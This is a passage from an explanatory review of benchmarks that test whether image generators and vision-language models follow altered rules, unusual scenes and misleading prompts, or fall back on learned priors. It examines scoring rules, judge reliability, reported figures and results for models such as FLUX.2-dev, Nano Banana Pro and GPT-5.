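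The picture's score is the weighted average. Suppose the weights are 2, 14 and 8, and a model produces a sharp picture of an ordinary wader for the explicit pool prompt. The picture gets full marks for integrity and none for the rest, so its score is 2 ÷ 24, or 0.08. The assessment point makes up between half and two thirds of the total weight, which is sensible because a beautiful picture of the wrong outcome should score close to zero.

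If the factual picture scores below 0.5, the scores for both counterfactual pictures in that scenario become zero. Lei and colleagues set this rule to avoid crediting a model with an apparent success when it can't draw the scene at all. They chose the threshold by asking people whether the main subjects were recognisable in 150 factual pictures, many of them borderline. A threshold of 0.5 matched people's judgements in 94% of cases, compared with 74% to 86% for the alternatives.

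This supports 0.5 as a test of whether a picture is recognisable, but the rule also exaggerates the drop the benchmark is meant to measure. Suppose a model fails a tenth of the factual pictures by chance, and its explicit pictures would average 0.60 in every scenario. The rule lowers its explicit average to 0.54, while the factual average stays the same. Weaker models lose the most because they fail more of the factual pictures. Also reporting the scores without the rule would solve this.

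Lei and colleagues also summarise the levels with two ratios:

- Prior Resistance Rate (PRR) = average explicit score ÷ √(average factual score)
- Reasoning Retention Rate (RRR) = average implicit score ÷ √(average explicit score)

The open model FLUX.2-dev scored 0.81, 0.42 and 0.26 at the three levels. Its PRR is 0.42 ÷ √0.81 = 0.42 ÷ 0.9 = 0.47, and its RRR is 0.26 ÷ √0.42 = 0.40. Both ratios can exceed 1, so they aren't rates in the usual sense. Because PRR divides by the square root of the factual score, a model can raise its PRR by drawing the factual scenes worse. If FLUX.2-dev had scored 0.64 on those scenes, its PRR would have risen to 0.53 without any improvement on the altered laws. Lei and colleagues call the ratios auxiliary, and PRR ranks the open models almost exactly as the plain explicit scores do, so the three averages are enough.

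### How newer models did

Lei and colleagues tested fourteen models and had two judges, Qwen3-VL and Gemini 3 Pro, score every picture separately. Each cell lists the two scores in that order.

| Model | Factual | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro (closed) | 0.95 / 0.93 | 0.67 / 0.76 | 0.59 / 0.67 |
| Nano Banana (closed) | 0.93 / 0.88 | 0.65 / 0.65 | 0.55 / 0.52 |
| GPT-Image-1.5 (closed) | 0.92 / 0.90 | 0.66 / 0.74 | 0.50 / 0.56 |
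| Seedream 5.0 (closed) | 0.91 / 0.89 | 0.63 / 0.73 | 0.51 / 0.61 |
| FLUX.2-dev (open) | 0.81 / 0.83 | 0.42 / 0.48 | 0.26 / 0.29 |
| BAGEL-CoT (open) | 0.88 / 0.82 | 0.44 / 0.42 | 0.30 / 0.26 |
| BAGEL (open) | 0.80 / 0.73 | 0.29 / 0.29 | 0.16 / 0.15 |
| Seven other open models | 0.74–0.83 / 0.66–0.80 | 0.30–0.38 / 0.21–0.38 | 0.19–0.24 / 0.11–0.23 |

The gap between closed and open models is real here, unlike in MMDT. Every closed model beat every open one at both counterfactual levels, whichever judge scored the pictures. These scores can't be compared directly with DALL·E 3's 33.5% on MMDT, because the items and scoring differ, but they show that the best image models now follow many altered laws.

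Most of the loss comes at the explicit level, where the prompt states the outcome to draw. With Qwen as the judge, FLUX.2-dev lost 39 points there and only 16 more when it had to infer the outcome. Nano Banana Pro lost 28 and then 8 more. The only exception is GPT-Image-1.5 with Gemini as the judge, which lost 16 and then 18 more. These results count against the paper's conclusion that reasoning about rules is the main bottleneck. For most models, following or rendering a stated outcome seems to be the bigger problem.

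The size of that first drop is uncertain, however, because the judges' instructions changed between levels. Qwen was told to act as a balanced assistant that could overlook minor flaws when judging factual pictures, but as a strict, adversarial judge looking for flaws when judging counterfactual ones. Lei and colleagues added the strictness because Qwen had given high marks to pictures that simply showed the ordinary outcome. The change was reasonable, but it will have lowered the counterfactual scores by some unknown amount. Gemini's instructions differed less between levels, and with Gemini as the judge, Nano Banana Pro's first drop shrinks from 28 points to 17.

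Gemini also has drawbacks, because it wrote both the scenarios and the scoring questions and is from the same family as the image model Nano Banana Pro. Two members of the research team scored 1,000 pictures by Nano Banana Pro and FLUX.2-dev without knowing which model had made each one. The paper measures agreement with a weighted kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

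| Pictures | Gemini and people | Qwen and people |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Factual | 0.71 | 0.77 |
| Explicit | 0.58 | 0.70 |
| Implicit | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| By Nano Banana Pro | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| By FLUX.2-dev | 0.58 | 0.75 |

The two people's agreement with each other was 0.85. Qwen agreed with them about equally well on both models' pictures, so it is probably the better judge for comparing models. Gemini gives the fairer comparison between the factual and explicit levels because its instructions were more even, though it was least reliable on the explicit pictures. Both judges found a drop for all fourteen models, so there is little doubt that the drop exists.

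Lei and colleagues also suggest that better knowledge of the ordinary world can make altered laws harder to follow. They cite Qwen-Image, which beat FLUX.2-dev on factual scenes but lost to it on explicit ones. This pattern held when they repeated the test with five random seeds and Qwen as the judge. But with Gemini as the judge, FLUX.2-dev was ahead on both kinds of scene, so the reversal did not appear. Across all fourteen models, the four with the highest factual scores also had the highest explicit scores.

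BAGEL-CoT, a version of BAGEL with reasoning enabled, gives better evidence about what goes wrong. Averaged over the five seeds, reasoning raised the implicit score from 0.17 to 0.29, as one would expect if it helps the model infer the outcome. But it also raised the explicit score from 0.30 to 0.44, even though explicit prompts already state the outcome. Reasoning may therefore help a model turn a confusing prompt into a clear plan for a picture.

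*Easier Painting Than Thinking* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also finds that image models handle implied content badly. It tested 38 text-to-image models on a benchmark of 1,080 prompts, some of which give a counterfactual premise that the model must apply to about ten items in the scene. The models did worse across the benchmark's eight kinds of reasoning than at drawing what a prompt states outright.

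### Symbols and rephrased prompts

Lei and colleagues ran further tests on the ten open models to find out why the scores fall. One test used 198 prompts with abstract symbols instead of realistic scenes. The prompts cover 33 rules, each in an ordinary form and several altered ones, such as gravity that pulls to the left. If models fail because they can't apply an altered rule, their scores should drop sharply on this test too.

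Altering the rules hardly lowered the scores of the ten models, which averaged 0.38 with the ordinary rules and 0.33 with the altered ones. Qwen-Image scored 0.40 on both, and FLUX.2-dev went from 0.53 to 0.52. Janus-Pro-7B had the largest proportional drop, from 0.19 to 0.07, while the other nine kept at least three quarters of their score. Lei and colleagues write that rule scores "collapse" to 0.37 of their ordinary value, but that figure describes only Janus-Pro-7B. These models are bad at drawing the result of *any* rule, and changing the rule makes little further difference, much as with MMDT's comment marks.

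The researchers also tested whether familiar names influence the models. They replaced the names of the target objects or attributes in the explicit prompts with descriptions, so "ice" might become "water frozen solid". If a name leads a model to draw a standard image, avoiding the name should help. All ten models improved, by 0.01 to 0.09, with an average gain of about 0.04. FLUX.2-dev improved most, from 0.42 to 0.51.

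Names therefore seem to matter a little, although some of the smallest gains are no larger than the variation between random seeds. A description also gives the model more detail about what to draw, which could help for reasons unrelated to priors. Rephrasing the factual prompts in the same way would have tested this, because any gain on those prompts could not come from avoiding a misleading prior.

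Lei and colleagues propose that particular words mislead diffusion models, which build a picture by gradually removing noise, while the concepts themselves mislead models that handle text and images in one system. The results from the ten models are too mixed to support this distinction. Show-o2, which handles text and images in one system, had the second-largest gain at 0.06, and two of the four diffusion models gained only 0.02.

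### Whether a counterfactual failure is hallucination

MMDT defines hallucination as any departure from the expected output, so a model that gets "two plus one" wrong counts as hallucinating. That mistake is arguably an arithmetic error rather than a hallucination. Because the definition groups arithmetic slips with misread instructions and invented objects, developers can't use it to work out what to fix.

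The label "hallucination" is especially strange for image questions. In MMDT's example, the photograph shows one dining table, and the correct counterfactual answer is two. A model that ignores the condition and says "one" has described the photograph accurately, but MMDT counts this as a hallucination. In most other tests, "two" would be the error. The three-part scheme of Liu and colleagues can explain the label, because the answer should be true of a hypothetical scene rather than of the photograph. But then the model's mistake is to answer about the photograph, which is a failure to follow the instruction.

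The hallucination label fits generated images better. If a prompt states that a person walks on top of the water and the model draws someone wading, the image contradicts the prompt in favour of what usually happens. That is very close to the standard account of hallucination, in which a prior overrides the input. It seems reasonable to call such failures hallucinations, as long as a control shows that the model can draw the outcome when nothing else in the prompt conflicts with it. CF-World doesn't include that control, but a prompt for a person standing on water, with no mention of surface tension, would provide it. Failures that appear only when the model has to infer the outcome are better described as weak reasoning.

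Wrong answers can also help to tell the cases apart. For the chairs, table and refrigerator, a reply of "two, one, one" repeats the original scene, while "one, two, zero" follows the condition but gets a sum wrong. C-VQA's yes-or-no questions make the first kind of error easy to spot, because most of the conditions are designed to reverse the original answer. ViperGPT, which answers image questions by writing and running short programs, got 95.0% of the original questions right and 28.2% of the reversed ones. Guessing would have got about half of the reversed questions right, so ViperGPT must often have been answering the original question. CF-World could similarly record how many of the failed pictures show the ordinary outcome.

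## Unusual combinations and altered familiar images

A test input can also conflict with a model's prior without asking the model to imagine anything. A picture of a five-legged dog conflicts with what a model has learned about dogs' legs, but anyone can answer "How many legs does this animal have?" by looking. A text-to-image prompt can do the same by requesting two things that rarely appear together, or a scene without something it usually contains. Because the model doesn't have to reason about a hypothetical change, an error is better evidence that it relied on its prior than an error on a counterfactual test would be.

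### MMDT's three kinds of pairs

For MMDT's co-occurrence scenario, Xu and colleagues counted how often two things appear together in COCO's captions. A pair can be two objects, or an object with a number, attribute, position or action. They added famous events and artworks, which gave three subsets:

| Subset | Image prompt | Image question |
|---|---|---|
| Usual companions, one missing | A surfboard without a beach | A tennis racket in a photograph from which software has erased the ball |
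| Rare pairs | An apple and a traffic light | A dog climbing a tree |
| Historical and cultural scenes | The moon landing without the American flag, or the D-Day landings with a bicycle | A Last Supper with eleven people, or a sleeping Mona Lisa |

One prompt describes Abbey Road with only two musicians instead of the four on the Beatles' album cover. The request is fair because the scene is physically possible.

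Xu and colleagues made the pictures for the questions in two ways. To remove an object's usual companion, they located the companion with an object detector and painted over it with Stable Diffusion 2's inpainting model, which fills a chosen area with plausible content. That content may include the same kind of object they were removing, such as another ball next to a tennis racket. For rare pairs, they generated new pictures with DALL·E 3 because open models rarely drew both objects. But DALL·E 3 got only 39.1% of MMDT's own rare-pair object prompts right, so the people who checked the pictures may have had to reject quite a few.

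One subset contains edited photographs and another contains generated pictures, so a difference between their scores could come from how the pictures were made. A useful control would be to erase something irrelevant, such as a patch of grass, and ask the same question.

### A sampling rule without units

To choose the common and rare pairs, Xu and colleagues drew them at random with this probability:

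p(pair) = exp(f of the pair) ÷ sum of exp(f) over all pairs

Here f is how often the two things appear together. They preferred this rule to a fixed cut-off because it needs no threshold and should give a varied sample.

Whether it does depends on the units of f, which the paper doesn't state. Suppose one pair appears in 100 captions and another in 90. If f is the raw count, the first pair is about 22,000 times as likely to be drawn (exp(10)). If f is a share of all captions, say 0.010 and 0.009, the first pair is only 1.001 times as likely (exp(0.001)).

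Neither version works well. With raw counts, the most frequent pair would be drawn almost every time unless another pair's count was within a few captions of it. With shares, the draw would be close to uniform, so most of the sample would be rare pairs, because most word pairs in a large collection of captions are rare. The formula also always gives the more frequent pair a higher probability, so it can't have produced a rare-pair subset from raw counts without another step. Taking the logarithm of the counts first would have been sensible, because the two pairs would then be drawn in the ratio 100 to 90.

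How often two words appear together is also an imperfect measure of their association. If "man" appears in 30% of captions and "street" in 10%, they would appear together in 3% by chance. They would count as a common pair even if neither made the other more likely. Dividing the observed frequency by the frequency expected by chance would identify associated pairs, such as "racket" and "ball", more reliably.

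### What the subsets show

These are the averages over tasks for each subset:

| Subset | Text-to-image | Best model | Image-to-text | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual companions | 25.2–44.7% | Flux | 46.5–61.1% | GPT-4o |
| Rare pairs | 14.6–55.6% | Flux | 34.3–61.1% | GPT-4V |
| Historical and cultural scenes | 25.8–43.8% | Flux | 30.9–46.5% | Nova Lite |
| All three | 27.0–48.0% | Flux | 42.1–53.7% | GPT-4o |

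Xu and colleagues write that DALL·E 2 did best on historical prompts, but in their results Flux scored slightly higher, at 43.8% to DALL·E 2's 42.9%. Some of these subsets are too small for either ranking to mean much.

They also conclude that most models rely heavily on what they learned in training, especially with rare pairs. The object scores for generated images fit this conclusion, since all eight models did worse at drawing two objects that rarely appear together (8.3–50.8%) than at drawing one object without its usual companion (44.1–63.7%). However, drawing two objects is harder than drawing one even if they often appear together, and, as with the zero counts, models that tend to omit things do better when something must be absent. Rare combinations are also not harder in general, because seven of the eight models scored higher on rare attribute pairs than on leaving out an attribute's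 usual companion. DALL·E 3, for example, scored 87.5% on the former and 24.7% on the latter.

A prompt for a tennis player "with no ball" has the same problem as the rusty hydrant prompt, since it names what should be absent. The designer could compare it with a prompt for a tennis player "with no giraffe". A model that draws both the ball and the giraffe has trouble with the word "no" rather than with tennis.

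### Two scores of exactly zero

Amazon's image-to-text models Nova Lite and Nova Pro both scored 0.0% on object questions about rare pairs, while the other eight models scored between 43.9% and 73.2%. The published percentages fit a set of 41 questions. If the questions are independent, a model with a true accuracy of 43.9% would get all 41 wrong less than once in a billion attempts.

Both models handled other questions about rare pairs normally. Nova Pro scored 80.0% on spatial relations and tied for the best score on attributes. The zeros therefore look more like a fault in the test than hallucination. Perhaps the requests failed, or the answers were in a format that the scoring couldn't parse. This is an inference, and Xu and colleagues count the zeros as ordinary errors in their averages.

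The zeros affect the ranking. Nova Pro came last in the co-occurrence scenario with 42.1%. If it had scored 68.3% on those questions, the median of the other eight models, its average would have been about 46.7% and it would have come fourth.

### Familiar things with one detail changed

*Vision Language Models are Biased* (Vo, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) introduced VLMBias, a benchmark that applies the idea behind the Last Supper item to many more subjects. It changes a detail of subjects familiar to the models and asks neutral questions such as "How many legs does this animal have?" Several earlier benchmarks instead put the misleading claim in the question, which makes it hard to tell whether the picture or the text caused the error.

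Vo and colleagues made the animal and logo images with image generators and wrote code to draw the rest. They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini.

| Subject | Change | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Animals | A third leg on a bird or a fifth on a mammal | 2.1% |
| Shoe and car logos | A changed graphic element, such as a fourth Adidas stripe | 6.1% |
| Flags | One star or stripe more or fewer | 9.3% |
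| Chess and xiangqi pieces | One piece missing or replaced | 26.3% |
| Game boards | One row or column more or fewer | 2.3% |
| Patterned grids | One cell that breaks the pattern | 22.4% |
| Optical illusions | Lines or circles that really do differ | 50.9% |

The average over the seven subjects is 17.05%, and 75.70% of all answers matched the familiar fact instead of the picture. The figure for illusions covers yes-or-no questions about both original and altered versions, so guessing would score about 50%. Without illusions, the average falls to 11.4%.

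All five models answered every question about 66 unaltered pictures correctly. This shows that they had learned the subjects' usual features, but not that they could count, because a model that recognises a puma could also score 100% by using the learned fact that pumas have four legs. Attributing errors on altered pictures to the prior requires evidence that the models could have counted correctly without it.

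### Prior or poor counting

The errors are fairly good evidence that the models rely on a prior. On the animals, 94% of wrong answers gave the normal number of legs. A model that simply counted badly should also have answered "three" or "six" for a five-legged dog. The extra legs are also visible enough for some models to count. Moondream-2B, a small model that its developers trained to count, got 74.4% of the animal questions right.

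Vo and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the output of the vision encoder in a small version of LLaVA-OneVision. The encoder turns a picture into numbers for the language model. The classifier told four-legged from five-legged mammals with 95.3% accuracy. The complete model scored 49.7%, and it answered "four" for 99.4% of the five-legged animals. They conclude that the encoder detects the extra leg and the language model overrides it.

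The classifier's task may have been easier than this suggests, because the fifth leg was added with an image editor. If the four-legged pictures were unedited, the classifier could have told the two kinds apart by traces of editing. Running the four-legged pictures through the same editor without adding a leg would rule this out.

Another of their experiments shows that the prior is only part of the problem. They gave o4-mini examples of normal and altered animals, then a hint that the next animal had an unusual number of legs. Answers with the normal number fell from 97.3% to 13.0%, but accuracy rose only from 0.2% to 8.3% because most of the new answers were also wrong. GPT-4.1 reached 60.8% accuracy with the same help, so it seems to have been much better at counting the legs once it stopped relying on the usual number.

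Removing the background raised the average accuracy of the five models from 17.1% to 38.1%, which Vo and colleagues take as evidence that the background triggers the familiar answer. But isolating the relevant part of the picture also makes it easier to inspect, which may account for some of the gain.

Some VLMBias items are also hard for people. Counting the lines on an enlarged Go board takes patience, and people with limited viewing time scored between about 45% and 96% on the benchmark. The animal items test priors better than the board items because they only require counting to five.

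### Scores in 2026

Newer models do much better on VLMBias. When Vo and colleagues added GPT-5, it scored 30.7%, mainly because it got 84.7% of the chess-piece questions right, but it scored only 4.8% on animals. *SABRE* (2026) reports 60.3% for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash.

The last figure may not be directly comparable with the original 17.05%, because *SABRE* lists both counting and yes-or-no questions, while the original average leaves out yes-or-no questions such as "Is this an animal with 4 legs?" But this difference can't explain the rise. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 16.0% on the original set and 20.6% on those yes-or-no questions, so no mixture of the two comes near 60%. Also, 60.3% may not be the record, since AnotherWrapper (2026), a website that compiles benchmark results, lists 83.6% for ByteDance's Seed 2.1 Pro, although it gives no details of the test.

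A higher score doesn't necessarily mean that a model relies less on priors in general. *Beyond Perception Errors* (2026) trained two Qwen2.5-VL models to count legs on simple computer-drawn birds and four-legged animals. Their accuracy on the VLMBias animals rose from 0% to between 22% and 35%, but they improved less, and less consistently, on the benchmark's other subjects. Developers could therefore raise the score by training a model on a narrow skill, so testing it on new subjects is more informative than rerunning the same benchmark.

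### Matched pairs of pictures

In *CounterCount* (2026), Alzahrani and colleagues present 554 pairs of images covering 379 subjects. For each pair, they used Google's image generator Nano Banana to make an ordinary picture, then had it change the number of one feature and keep everything else the same. Most of the counts are small, so a model is less likely to fail because it can't count that high.

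Sixteen models averaged 91.6% accuracy on the ordinary pictures and 49.5% on the altered ones. Claude Sonnet 5 scored highest on the ordinary pictures, at 96.9%, but only 47.5% on the altered ones, where the open model Gemma-4-31B scored 64.6%. The questions were multiple-choice with four options, but guessing doesn't explain the scores, since the models still averaged 46.8% on the altered pictures when they had to supply the number themselves.

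People scored 98.9% and 97.5%. The comparison with models slightly favours people, because each human answer is the majority vote of 25 annotators, while each model answer comes from a single model. The human scores still show that the altered pictures are clear, as MMDT's definition of hallucination requires.

The best evidence for a prior comes from comparing additions with removals. Models gave the usual number for 64–67% of pictures with something removed, but only 22–36% of those with something added. Poor counting would produce the opposite pattern, because removing a leg leaves fewer legs to count. A horse with three visible legs may have a fourth behind them, so "four" can be a sensible answer, but Alzahrani and colleagues checked that the edited area was fully visible, which should limit this problem.

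They also tested whether recognising the subject triggers the familiar answer. Replacing "parrot" with "animal" in the question made almost no difference, so the word isn't the main cause. Blurring everything except the counted parts raised accuracy by 4.3 points, as did a warning that some pictures had been altered. The gain from blurring is much smaller than the 21 points gained by removing backgrounds in VLMBias. The pictures and models differ, but the gap supports the suspicion that some of the VLMBias gain came from making details easier to see.

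Alzahrani and colleagues switched off step-by-step reasoning for their main results. Turning it on for four open models added an average of 3.8 points, so reasoning would probably not close the gap for those models. Alzahrani and colleagues did not report the same test for the two closed models, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna.

A pair also shows when an edit has *not* made the task harder. *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026) gives these results for GPT-5:

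| Type of item | Original pictures correct | Edited pictures correct | Edited pictures answered from the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting | 93.2% | 15.1% | 84.5% |
| Existence | 97.1% | 57.7% | 36.5% |
| Fashion | 67.8% | 44.3% | 54.5% |
| Medical | 60.8% | 31.5% | 66.3% |
| Industry | 72.6% | 85.1% | 14.5% |

The counting result is due almost entirely to the edit, because GPT-5 could answer nearly all of the original questions. The medical result is harder to interpret because the model already got 39% of the originals wrong. On industrial pictures, the model did better after the edit, which the 14.5% in the last column doesn't show on its own.

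### Swapping an object in a photograph

Matched pictures can also help separate errors caused by the request from errors caused by the scene. Li, Juvekar and colleagues (2025) do this in *Counterfactual Segmentation Reasoning* for models that outline an object instead of describing it. Their benchmark, HalluSegBench, has 3,673 pairs of pictures in which an image editor has replaced one object with a similar one. In one pair, a blue bus becomes a yellow taxi while the rest of the street stays the same.

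The researchers ask for both vehicles in both pictures, and a model should outline nothing when the requested vehicle is absent. They measure each outline by its overlap with the vehicle in the picture, which is the area the two share divided by the total area they cover. From these overlaps they calculate two drops:

- Text drop = overlap for "bus" in the bus picture − overlap for "taxi" in the bus picture
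- Image drop = overlap for "bus" in the bus picture − overlap for "bus" in the taxi picture

Suppose the three overlaps are 0.80, 0.20 and 0.50. The text drop is then 0.60 and the image drop is 0.30. A small drop is bad because it means the model outlined the wrong vehicle almost as readily as the right one. This model would be more likely to mistake the new taxi for a bus than to mistake the original bus for a taxi.

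Li and colleagues found that pattern was more common across the models they tested and attribute it to reliance on the surrounding scene. A street that originally contained a bus may still make a bus seem likely. Alternatively, the models may have trouble recognising the edited object. Their outlines for "taxi" in the taxi picture would show whether they do, but neither drop uses that result. Models that are bad at outlining also score poorly on both drops, even if they never outline the wrong vehicle. For example, a model with overlaps of 0.20, 0 and 0 has drops of only 0.20. Reporting all four overlaps would solve both problems.

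## Misleading preambles and false premises

VLMBias and CounterCount pair an altered picture with a neutral question. A designer can instead leave the picture ordinary and put the misleading content in the text. There are three common ways to do this, shown here for a photograph of a parked black motorcycle with nobody on it.

| Device | Example | What the model should do |
|---|---|---|
| Related but distracting talk | "Many collectors prefer red motorcycles. What colour is this one?" | Ignore the remark, which may well be true |
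| False statement | "The image shows a red motorcycle. What colour is its fuel tank?" | Answer from the image and correct the statement |
| False premise | "What is written on the rider's helmet?" | Point out that there is no rider |

A false premise is the least obvious of these. The question wrongly presupposes that there is a rider, so any answer in the expected form ("It says Honda") implies the same.

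Text-to-image models can be tested with distracting preambles but not with false premises about an image, because the image doesn't exist yet when the prompt is written. A prompt can still contradict itself.

### Preambles in MMDT's image prompts

Xu and colleagues started with short requests for a single type of object, using the 80 COCO object types and 170 of their own. For each request, Llama 3 wrote a distracting passage and worked it into the prompt, following several handwritten examples. In one prompt, a passage about ovens of various shapes comes before the request for a square one. The researchers built the counting, attribute and spatial prompts in a similar way, which gave 1,000 candidates, and kept the 500 on which the surrogate models performed worst.

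The oven prompt is fair because the final request is clear. But Xu and colleagues also say the passages contain information inconsistent with the request, which could make some prompts ambiguous. If a passage describes a kitchen with a round oven and the prompt then requests a square one, a reader can't tell whether the square oven should replace the round one or stand beside it.

| Model | Objects | Counts | Attributes | Spatial relations | Average |
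|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DALL·E 3 | 67.2% | 16.0% | 76.0% | 24.0% | 45.8% |
| Nova Canvas | 66.4% | 14.4% | 48.0% | 15.2% | 36.0% |
| Flux | 60.0% | 11.2% | 47.2% | 24.0% | 35.6% (recalculated) |
| Five other models | 44.0–64.0% | 8.8–13.6% | 44.0–50.4% | 5.6–9.6% | 28.4–32.0% |

The counting scores are very low, and Xu and colleagues conclude that models struggle to draw the right number of objects when a prompt misleads them. But the preambles may not be the main reason. Before selection, the surrogates got 16% to 23% of the misleading counting prompts right, compared with 23% to 37% of MMDT's ordinary ones. The two pools contain different requests, so this gap doesn't reliably measure the harm done by preambles. On objects, the same comparison would suggest that preambles help, since all three surrogates scored 2 to 14 points higher with them, probably because the misleading prompts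 request simpler pictures. Running each request with and without its preamble would have shown the preambles' effect directly.

### Flux's three averages

The table above gives Flux's average as 35.6%, the mean of its four task scores, because MMDT reports two conflicting averages. Its detailed results list 41.6% and its headline table lists 23.8%.

The lower figure, 23.8, is probably a spreadsheet error, since it is exactly the sum of the object, counting and spatial scores divided by four. The origin of 41.6 is less clear. It could come from adding the spatial score twice or from averaging Flux's six scenario scores with the correct 35.6%. In the second case, someone may have copied the wrong number.

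| Flux's score for misleading prompts | Rank among eight models | Flux's average over all six scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| 23.8% (headline table) | 8th | 39.7% |
| 35.6% (mean of the task scores) | 3rd | 41.6% |
| 41.6% (detailed results) | 2nd | 42.6% |

DALL·E 3 ranks first on misleading prompts whichever figure is right. With the correct average, Flux is 10 points behind DALL·E 3 and slightly behind Nova Canvas, although Xu and colleagues write that DALL·E 3 and Flux "deliver comparable performance" and are the only two models above 40%.

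MMDT's headline average over all six scenarios uses the 23.8% figure, which puts Flux one point ahead of DALL·E 3's 38.7%. Without the error, Flux leads by about three points. That lead depends on Flux's high score for drawing text in the OCR scenario. If that scenario were excluded, DALL·E 3 would be ahead by about four points.

### Misleading questions in MMDT

For image-to-text models, Xu and colleagues wrote questions that contradict the human captions of COCO photographs, for example by mentioning an object that isn't there. They wrote 250 questions for each of the five tasks, reviewed them by hand and selected 500. The scenario has the same name for text-to-image models, but it tests them with distracting text instead of false claims about images.

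| Model | Objects | Counts | Attributes | Spatial relations | Actions | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Lite | 85% | 94% | 91% | 71% | 61% | 80.4% |
| Nova Pro | 86% | 77% | 76% | 65% | 50% | 70.8% |
| GPT-4V | 59% | 25% | 75% | 48% | 54% | 52.2% |
| GPT-4o | 19% | 22% | 81% | 63% | 47% | 46.4% (recalculated) |
| Llama 3.2 | 41% | 17% | 75% | 49% | 43% | 45.0% |
| Five other models | 6–63% | 7–10% | 15–67% | 10–36% | 2–42% | 8.2–34.2% |

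MMDT lists GPT-4o's average as 43.2%, which is another mistake. The correct figure puts it ahead of Llama 3.2 instead of behind it.

Amazon's Nova models stand out, especially on counts, where Nova Lite scored 94% and the best model from another company scored 25%. They may be unusually good at noticing false claims, or they may tend to object whether or not a claim is false. MMDT can't distinguish these explanations because every question in this scenario contains a false claim, and an answer passes if it includes a negative word such as "no" or "not". A model that objected to everything would therefore score 100%, and only questions with true premises would expose it.

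Xu and colleagues report that Nova Pro is the best image-to-text model on average, ahead of GPT-4o, but the misleading scenario affects this result. Over the other five scenarios, GPT-4o averages 44.9% and Nova Pro 42.1%.

### The same question with three contexts

*PhD* (Prompted visual Hallucination evaluation Dataset; Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2024) has the controls that MMDT lacks. It presents each question about an ordinary photograph in three ways: alone, after an "inaccurate" context, and after an "incorrect" one.

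The researchers began with questions and answers from an existing dataset. If the correct answer was that a motorcycle is black, they needed a wrong but tempting colour. CLIP, a model that measures how well a text matches an image, ranked other colours against the photograph, and red came first. People replaced the top-ranked word when it was unsuitable, which happened for 8% to 16% of samples, depending on the task.

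ChatGPT then wrote a sentence containing the wrong word and combined it with the photograph's human-written captions in the style of a web article or news report. In the inaccurate version, the article mentions the word without emphasis and without directly contradicting the picture. In the incorrect version, the article states that the object is in the picture, as in "There is a toy ball in the image." The inaccurate version corresponds roughly to distracting talk, and the incorrect version to false statements.

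Each of the 33,688 questions appears in all three modes. Half have the answer "yes" and half "no", so a model that always objects would get only half of them right. The photograph and the question stay the same while the context changes, so the drop in accuracy with each context measures that context's effect.

Both drops still include any effect of reading an article first. An article made from the captions alone would be an easy control, since each context combines accurate captions with one misleading sentence. Liu and colleagues also only spot-checked the contexts, so some of the "inaccurate" ones may contradict the picture more directly than they should.

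### HalluScope's four questions

False premises have the best-controlled test of the three devices. Khayatan, Parekh and colleagues (2026), in *When Prompts Override Vision*, introduce HalluScope, which asks four questions about each photograph:

1. Is an object there that is really present?
2. Is a randomly chosen absent object there?
3. Is an absent object there that one would *expect* in such a scene?
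4. What is some detail of that same expected object, as if it were there?

To find the expected object, they used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which measures how much more often two things appear together than chance would predict:

PMI(a, b) = log [ P(a and b) ÷ (P(a) × P(b)) ]

P(a) is the share of photographs that contain object a, and P(a and b) is the share that contain both. Suppose that 200 of 10,000 photographs contain a baseball bat, 400 contain a baseball cap and 160 contain both. If the two objects appeared independently, we would expect 8 photographs to contain both. The ratio of 160 to 8 is 20, and its natural logarithm, about 3.0, is the PMI. If two objects never appear together, HalluScope sets their PMI to zero.

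For each candidate object, Khayatan and colleagues added up its PMI with everything in the photograph, counting negative values as zero. The highest-scoring candidate absent from the photograph became the expected object. This method avoids the main weakness of MMDT's co-occurrence counts, which rate any two common words as a pair, but it has the opposite weakness of favouring rare objects. In the example above, an object that appears in just one photograph, next to a bat, would have a ratio of 50 and outrank the cap.

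One of their photographs shows a baseball game with a person, a bat, a belt, sunglasses and a chair. The ten highest-scoring candidates are mostly sensible, such as a glove and a knee pad, but include a power outlet. The expected object is a baseball cap. The first three questions ask whether the picture shows a bat, a statue and a cap, in that order. The fourth is "What logo appears on the baseball cap worn by the batter?"

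GPT-5 mini, a small OpenAI model, wrote the questions with false premises from the photograph's caption and the name of the expected object. HalluScope has two sets of 3,000 photographs, which differ in where the candidate objects came from. These are the results for the set based on COCO's object labels:

| Model | Present object | Random absent object | Expected absent object | False premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
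| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 94.8% | 91.1% | 54.6% | 6.3% |
| Molmo-7B-D | 97.5% | 85.6% | 61.2% | 29.1% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 98.6% | 94.1% | 64.9% | 41.6% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 92.5% | 97.9% | 86.8% | 59.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 94.0% | 97.2% | 81.5% | 64.8% |

In the last column, a model is right if it doesn't accept that the object is there. Every model's scores also fall in the same order on the other set, where candidates came from an object detector. Newer models don't always do better. InternVL3.5 came out in 2025, a year after Qwen2-VL, but accepts many more false premises.

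### Why the four questions point to a cause

If a test uses only false premises, a low score could come from poor image recognition, a learned association such as that between baseball games and caps, or a tendency to accept whatever the question assumes. HalluScope changes one of these factors at a time.

The models' answers about present and random absent objects show that they can usually recognize what is in the photographs. The statue and the cap are both absent, so the correct answer to both questions is "no". The main difference is that a cap is more likely at a baseball game, and LLaVA scores 36.5 points lower on plausible objects like the cap. The last two questions concern the same cap in the same photograph, yet LLaVA loses another 48.3 points between them. Poor image recognition and the cap's plausibility can't explain this second drop, because both are the same for the two questions.

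LLaVA correctly said that the expected object was absent in 54.6% of photographs but resisted the false premise in only 6.3%. So in at least 48.3% of photographs, it denied that the object was there but went along with a question that assumed it was. That is at least 88% of its correct denials. For Qwen2.5-VL, the minimum is 16.7% of photographs, or about a fifth of its correct denials.

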